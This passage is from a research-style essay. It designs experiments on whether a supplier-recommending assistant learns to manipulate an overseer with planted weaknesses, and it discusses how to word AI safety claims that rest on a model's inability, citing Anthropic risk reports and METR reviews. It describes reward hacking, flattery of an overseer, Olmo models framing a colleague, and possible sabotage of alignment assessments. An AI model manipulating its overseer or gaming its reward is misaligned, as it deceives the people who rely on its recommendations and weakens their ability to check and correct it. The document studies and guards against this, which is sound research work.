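A full study could combine these tests for the assistant that recommends suppliers. The researchers would prepare several thousand purchasing decisions, each with a complete file that identifies the best supplier. A language model would act as the overseer during training because paying people to rate every recommendation would cost too much. A small group of volunteers would repeat the main comparisons.

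The proxy reward would be the overseer's approval. To measure the true reward, the researchers would record how often she chose the best supplier and whether she could afterwards name the main drawback of her choice. Neither measure requires an agreed definition of manipulation. Independent reviewers could still label the recommendations as manipulative or not, and the researchers would report how often the reviewers disagreed.

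The researchers would also give the simulated overseer weaknesses. She might trust a confident tone, approve more readily after a reminder of a past success, and stop checking recommendations after a month of flattery. The starting model would exploit the first weakness often, the second rarely, and the third almost never. Because the researchers would know the weaknesses in advance, they could measure how many their detector missed.

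They would then compare four systems built from the same starting model:

- one that trains for approval without a limit
- one that trains the same way but stops after a fixed number of steps
- one that picks at random from the top tenth of the starting model's recommendations
- one whose training reward stops rising once approval reaches 80

The researchers would write down their predictions before running the experiments. If the starting model hints in 1% of its recommendations that the overseer's superiors would dislike a delay, the system that picks from the top tenth should do so in at most 10%, however many candidates it ranks. The system that stops early should lose its margin when a more efficient algorithm trains it for the same number of steps. The capped system should manipulate more on decisions where every supplier is poor, because honest recommendations then fall short of 80.

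The researchers could also test whether imprecision keeps the assistant away from the line by training several versions with different amounts of randomness in their wording. According to the earlier bell-curve calculation, halving the randomness would raise manipulation from 3.4% to 9.2%, while the overseer's complaints would stay at 1%. About 270 labelled recommendations from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Detecting an increase from 0.01% to 0.1% would take more than 10,000 from each.

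These numbers account for variation between recommendations but not between training runs. Two training runs of the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, differing only in random seed, produced models that framed a colleague in 65% and 39% of tests. The study would need several runs of each system, because more recommendations from one run can't show how much runs differ.

The researchers would describe the overseer's weaknesses to half of the assistants to help the search. They should write neutral, permissive and forbidding versions of the descriptions, because a model may treat a description as permission. When Golechha and colleagues tried six such variations, the model learned to hack with every one, soonest when the prompt included a request to hack and latest when it didn't. Describing weaknesses the overseer doesn't have would also show whether merely mentioning weaknesses makes the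 assistant more manipulative.

Some results would fit neither kind of limit neatly. For example, an assistant without a cap might know about the weaknesses, train for ten times as long and still recommend suppliers honestly. Neither weak search nor a designed limit would explain that result. The assistant would have a sturdier disposition than the Olmo models had, but the researchers couldn't say how much more pressure it would withstand.

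### Wording a claim that rests on weakness

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (2024) illustrates the main kinds of argument with the example of a diamond that someone might steal. An inability argument is like saying that an infant can't steal it. A control argument is like saying that the robber is in jail, and a trustworthiness argument is like saying that a person wouldn't steal it even if he could. The paper also describes deference arguments, which rely on the judgment of a credible AI adviser.

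A model may be able to use an exploit even if it never has. If it just hasn't found the exploit, a single sentence from a user may be enough for it to start. An infant, however, lacks the ability to steal a diamond, even with directions to the safe. To show that a model has this kind of inability, evaluators should give it as much help as a real user, document or later training run might, and test whether it still fails.

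*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that only early safety cases will rely on arguments from inability, because systems will eventually pass the capability thresholds these arguments depend on. The stakes will also be higher by then, so developers need to prepare other arguments before inability arguments fail.

Anthropic has already based safety claims partly on what a model cannot do. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 claimed that the model was unable to undermine the company's alignment assessment, in part because it was not reliable enough on complex tasks. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued more broadly that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low for its models as of July 15.

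METR reviewed that case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

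The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it couldn't include direct tests of the models. Even so, the reason for the low risk matters as much as the finding itself. A more capable successor might inherit safety that came from alignment training, but it would by definition lose some of the safety that came from limited capability.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.

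A claim that rests on weakness should therefore state what the developer tested and under what conditions. "The assistant does not manipulate its overseer" promises too much. A better claim would read:

"We told this version of the assistant about the overseer's known weaknesses, and had it choose from at most eight drafts without internet access. Our detector found no manipulation in 10,000 independent purchasing decisions. The detector catches about half of planted cases, so the rate of manipulation on decisions like these is below 0.06% with 95% confidence. This claim does not cover any version with further training."

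The claim should also list the events that end it, which include further training, new tools, longer tasks, additional drafts and changes to the reward. Publishing an exploit should end any claim that depends on the model not having found it, since users can describe the exploit to the current model and the next one may be trained on descriptions of it. Golechha and colleagues note that documents about reward hacking could easily enter a model's training data, and may already have done so.

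Developers can also specify which later models a claim covers. Anthropic's (2025) pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 set out conditions for extending its conclusions to other models. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. A company's internal models and training runs also keep changing between releases. METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments of a single model at its public release.

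The sampling bound can help set an expiry point. Suppose the current bound is 0.03% and the developer will tolerate at most 1%. The claim then still holds if the exploit becomes 33 times as frequent. If that frequency grows tenfold every 100 training steps, the claim expires after about 150 steps. Usually nobody knows the growth rate, so the claim should expire as soon as training resumes and stay expired until somebody repeats the test.

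A designed limit can keep the same measurement valid for longer. If the 0.03% bound applies to single drafts from a model with fixed parameters, choosing from at most eight drafts can raise the rate to no more than 0.24%, as long as the decisions and the information available to the model remain similar to those in the test.
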